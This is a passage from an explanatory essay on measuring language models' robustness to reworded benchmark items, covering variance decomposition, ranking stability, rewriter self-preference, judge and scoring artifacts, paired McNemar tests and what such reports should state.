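| Mistral-Large | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3.3-70B | 45.9% |
| Mistral-Large | Mistral-Large | Mistral-Large | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | Mistral-Large | Mistral-Large | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B | 34.0% |

The paper describes these shifts as within the confidence intervals of the individual results, but those intervals extend at most 4.4 points either way, and the largest shift is 11.9 points. Changing only the rewriter made a difference of just 1.7 points, but changing the validator and judge together removed about a fifth of the apparent losses, so the size of the effect depends considerably on which models check the variants and mark the answers.

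The order of the models from most to least fragile hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. This supports comparisons between models, although the order may be stable partly because models with more correct answers have more answers that can become wrong.

No person checked the validator or the judge. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that all the models they tried could share a blind spot, and that a judge could be more lenient towards answers to one version than to the other. Until someone reads a sample, it is best to treat the losses as the combined effect of wording, bad variants, scoring and noise.

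### Brittlebench and the split between items and wording

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues avoid reducing many wordings to a single worst case. They ask how much of the variation in a model's results comes from some questions being harder than others, and how much from changes of wording within a question. Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question i correctly in wording j, and 0 otherwise. Then

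Var(Y) = Varᵢ(average of Yᵢⱼ over j) + averageᵢ(variance of Yᵢⱼ over j).

The first term is the variation between questions, and the second is the variation within them. Suppose a model answers four questions in four wordings each:

| Question | Correct wordings | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

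The question averages have a variance of 0.172, and the variance across wordings of the same question averages 0.0625. Wording therefore accounts for 27% of the total variance of 0.234.

In the real data, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the share attributed to wording includes run-to-run noise, and they describe it as an upper bound. If a model had a 70% chance of answering any question correctly in any wording, nearly all of its variance would appear to come from wording, even though wording had no effect.

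The share of variance due to wording also depends on which changes the researchers included. These ranged from paraphrases to typos and rows of quotation marks, and a harsher set would raise the share. For example, wrapping prompts in quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points, while paraphrasing them didn't lower it. So even if half the variance comes from wording, paraphrasing a benchmark won't necessarily lower a model's score, let alone halve it.

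GPT-4o's paraphrases came in three styles. This table shows the change in average score over six multiple-choice benchmarks for the style on which each model did worst, next to the change from merely adding spaces around punctuation:

| Model | Original score | Least favourable paraphrase | Spaces around punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | −5.66 | −3.68 |
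| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | −0.49 | −0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | −0.88 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | +1.78 | −1.10 |

GPT-5 lost 5.66 points on paraphrased items, but most of that fall may have nothing to do with paraphrasing as such, because it also lost 3.68 points from spaces around punctuation, 3.78 from merged words and about 4 from an added persona. Its score hardly changed when the researchers put spaces, quotation marks or blank lines before and after the prompt.

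Memorisation of the exact wording is unlikely to explain the change in score, because adding a persona leaves the question itself intact. A more plausible explanation is a difference between runs, or in how often the program extracted GPT-5's answer. Rerunning the original questions would be an easy way to check.

The 5.66-point average is also uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval ran from 0.69 to 12.35 points, so the average depends heavily on which benchmarks it includes. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the result may not apply to its usual settings.

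### Whether rewording changes the ranking

Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Lunardi and colleagues appear to have found the opposite when they tested 34 models on GPT-4o mini's paraphrases of six benchmarks. Most models lost accuracy (28 did on MMLU, where one improved), but the rankings stayed largely the same on every benchmark.

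The two studies measure different things. The 63% includes any change of order, even a swap between two nearly equal models, and covers typos and formatting as well as paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses, and found values above 0.9. But their 34 models form 561 pairs, and tau would still be 0.9 if 28 of those pairs had reversed. The models' average scores also ranged from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were not close. It seems safe to use a paraphrased benchmark to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to choose between two models a point apart.

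Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some of the lost accuracy was memorisation, because paraphrasing lowered the scores of more models on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data. The evidence is weak, since the correlation was −0.33 across only six benchmarks and was not statistically significant. Invalid paraphrases would also lower almost every model's score.

### Are model-written paraphrases easier?

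The paraphrases in Brittlebench lowered scores much less than typos did, and some models scored slightly higher on them than on the original questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may handle free rewording well, or that GPT-4o made the questions easier. A model tends to write in standard, predictable language, so it may make an awkward question clearer while rewording it. Model-written text may also be easier for other models to process than human text.

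The results don't settle whether the paraphrases were easier in themselves. Llama 3.1 70B gained about 2 points from paraphrases when the prompt contained only the question, but lost 3 to 4 when it also contained worked examples. Easier paraphrases should have helped in both cases. Someone could test this by having people and GPT-4o paraphrase the same questions, checking both sets for errors and comparing scores.

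A rewriter's wording may also favor models from its own family. The clearest evidence concerns tests that models write from scratch. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts, mostly in languages with little training data such as Bemba and Aymara, then translated all the texts into English. An independent scoring program ranked the three translations of each text. Each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and each model ranked itself first.

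Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition in the models' writing. Each model's texts resembled one another even on different topics, and 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated the same short phrases many times. A model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. The effect is probably much smaller in English, where models write more varied text.

The most relevant result for rewritten tests comes from *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compared seven models on human-written benchmarks and on benchmarks the models had written themselves. To adjust for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. A model's relative score was higher on its own benchmark than on the human-written one, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

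They then measured three possible causes separately. To isolate style, each model paraphrased the human-written questions and kept the human answers, which is exactly what a researcher does when rewriting a benchmark:

| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Style of the wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong reference answers that match the model's own mistakes | 0.092 | 0.055 |

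If the reference models average 60%, the style advantage accounts for about 1.2 percentage points in mathematics and 0.4 in language understanding, which matters only when two models' scores are very close. Wrong reference answers account for 5.5 and 3.3 points, so the risk is much greater when the rewriter also supplies new answers, as it must if it changes the numbers in a problem. Yuan and colleagues tested each model on its own paraphrases, so a different model from the same family might gain less.

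A researcher can measure the advantage directly by having two families rewrite the same items:

| Model tested | Items rewritten by family A | Items rewritten by family B |
|---|---|---|
| From family A | 82% | 79% |
| From family B | 75% | 76% |

The model from family A scores 3 points higher on its own family's wording, and the model from family B scores 1 point higher on its own family's wording. The average advantage is therefore 2 points. Differences in the models' ability and in the difficulty of the two sets cancel out because both models answer both sets. BenchDrift used two rewriters but reports only averages over all eight models, which could obscure a gain for Mistral-7B on Mistral's wording.

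### When the scoring changes the score

A model can answer a reworded question correctly but in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognize, such as "thirteen each" instead of "13". *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and found that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid answer matching and from taking the option the model rates most probable as its answer. With an LLM judge, scores varied much less and the ranking of models was more stable.

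But judges are sensitive to wording too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's instructions without changing the answers. On a reading-comprehension benchmark, GPT-4o moved between first and third place and a Qwen model between first and fourth. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that a judge may also give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so part of the disagreement after rewording is noise. Researchers should therefore use the same judge and instructions for both versions of a benchmark, and have a person mark some of the answers.

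One result in BenchDrift looks like a scoring problem. Qwen3-8B scored higher than the older Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, but only 48.0% on the original GSM8K, compared with 87.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The judge also marked Qwen3-8B wrong on a simple "suppose" version of the earlier fruit problem. The model may have answered incorrectly, but it is also possible that a length limit cut off its answers or that the judge misgraded them. Reading a few dozen of its answers would show which.

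The choice of denominator can produce an even larger false drop. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) had nine models predict the output of short Python programs before and after rule-based edits. One edit removed the last one or two iterations from a loop and wrote them out after it. GPT-5.2's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programs, fell from 97.1% to 29.0%, and Gemini 3's fell from 100% to 29.6%. They conclude that even the best models lack a stable understanding of code.

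All nine models kept a similar share of their original score, between 24% and 33%, whether they started at 33% or 100%. That would be odd if the test measured understanding, but one would expect it if only about 30% of the programs contained a loop that the edit could change and the researchers calculated the score over all programs. In that case, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 would have gotten nearly every edited program right. Knowing how many programs each edit applied to would settle the question.

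Renaming variables, which is possible in almost any program, seemed to help most models. Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 62.6% to 76.6%. Each program had up to two renamed versions, and the score counts distinct programs with a correct prediction. If one correct prediction was enough, models had up to two chances at each renamed program, and the gain may partly come from counting the better attempt, as BenchDrift's Best score does on a larger scale. Comparing one edited version with the original, using only programs that have both, would remove the extra chance and ensure that both scores cover the same programs.

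A lower score on rewritten items doesn't necessarily show that a model misunderstood the tasks, even when the scoring is accurate. When Romanou and colleagues applied a group of word-level changes to HumanEval's prompts, including splitting words, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 37.2% to under 1%. The models had copied the split words into their code, writing `numbe r` for `number`, so the programs no longer ran.

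### A paired comparison

The original and reworded tests contain the same items, so the most useful numbers are how many items changed in each direction. Here is how the fall from 80% to 74% might look with 500 items:

| | Right on the reworded item | Wrong on the reworded item |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 350 | 50 |
| Wrong on the original | 20 | 80 |

Only the 70 items that changed carry information about the difference. If rewording had no overall effect, each of them would be as likely to have gone one way as the other. *McNemar's test* measures how far the split is from even. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it to compare models' results on the same 164 programming problems under different prompts. If b items went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right,

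χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c), or z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Here z = 30/√70 = 3.6, so a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 3,000 times. The score fell by 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.8 to 9.2.

Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions would give a z of only 2.3. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) explains that this overstates the error and can hide a real difference. It also notes that some items change from right to wrong even when the model is unchanged. Such noise tends to add about equally to b and c, so it makes a real fall harder to detect but doesn't usually create a false one.

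Now suppose people read the variants and find 15 invalid ones, all among the 50 items that went from right to wrong. Removing these items from both versions leaves 485. Accuracy now falls by 3.1 points, from 385/485 (79.4%) to 370/485 (76.3%), with z = 15/√55 = 2.0 and a confidence interval of about 0.1 to 6.1 points. The invalid variants made up only 3% of the test, but they caused nearly half of the apparent fall and most of its statistical significance.

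Both the lost and the gained items need checking. A researcher who reads only the 50 lost items will find only errors that made the model look worse, but the 20 gained items may include variants that leak part of the solution. If 5 of them do, removing those as well leaves 35 losses and 15 gains among 480 items, and the fall in score grows to 4.2 points (z = 2.8). It's best to check all the items, or a random sample if there are too many, and to hide the model's results from the checkers.

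If each item has several variants, the researcher should average the model's results for each item before comparing items. Treating 500 items with five variants each as 2,500 independent tests would make the confidence interval too narrow, because a model that fails one variant of a hard problem tends to fail the others. A large z shows only that something changed the score. The model may no longer benefit from memorisation, or the new wording may be harder.

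### What to report

A report of scores on rewritten items should state:

- **The rewrite.** The rewriter's exact version, the prompt, the kinds of change it made and the number of variants per item.
- **The items.** How many the benchmark had, how many the rewriter refused or the validator rejected, and how many remain in both versions.
- **Validity.** The residual invalid rate from human labels, with its confidence interval, and the scores with and without the items that people rejected.
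- **Paired results.** Accuracy on the same items in both versions, the numbers of items lost and gained, and an interval for the difference.
- **Noise.** How many results changed when the researchers repeated the original test, and the settings and hardware they used.
- **Scoring.** The scoring method or judge, its instructions, and how often it agreed with a person on each version.
- **Comparison models.** The change for a clean model, if there is one, and for models outside the rewriter's family.
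- **Worst-case scores.** If the report includes any, the number of variants behind them, the average accuracy over variants and the worst-case score for the same number of repeats of the original.

For the example above, a researcher might write: "People who had not seen the model's answers rejected 15 of the 500 variants. On the other 485 items, the model's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 76.3% (35 items lost, 20 gained; 95% interval 0.1 to 6.1 points). When we repeated the original test, the model lost 9 items and gained 8. The accuracy of a model trained before the benchmark existed fell by 2.5 points on the same items." Most readers would see from this that the rewording probably had a small effect and that there is hardly any evidence of memorisation.
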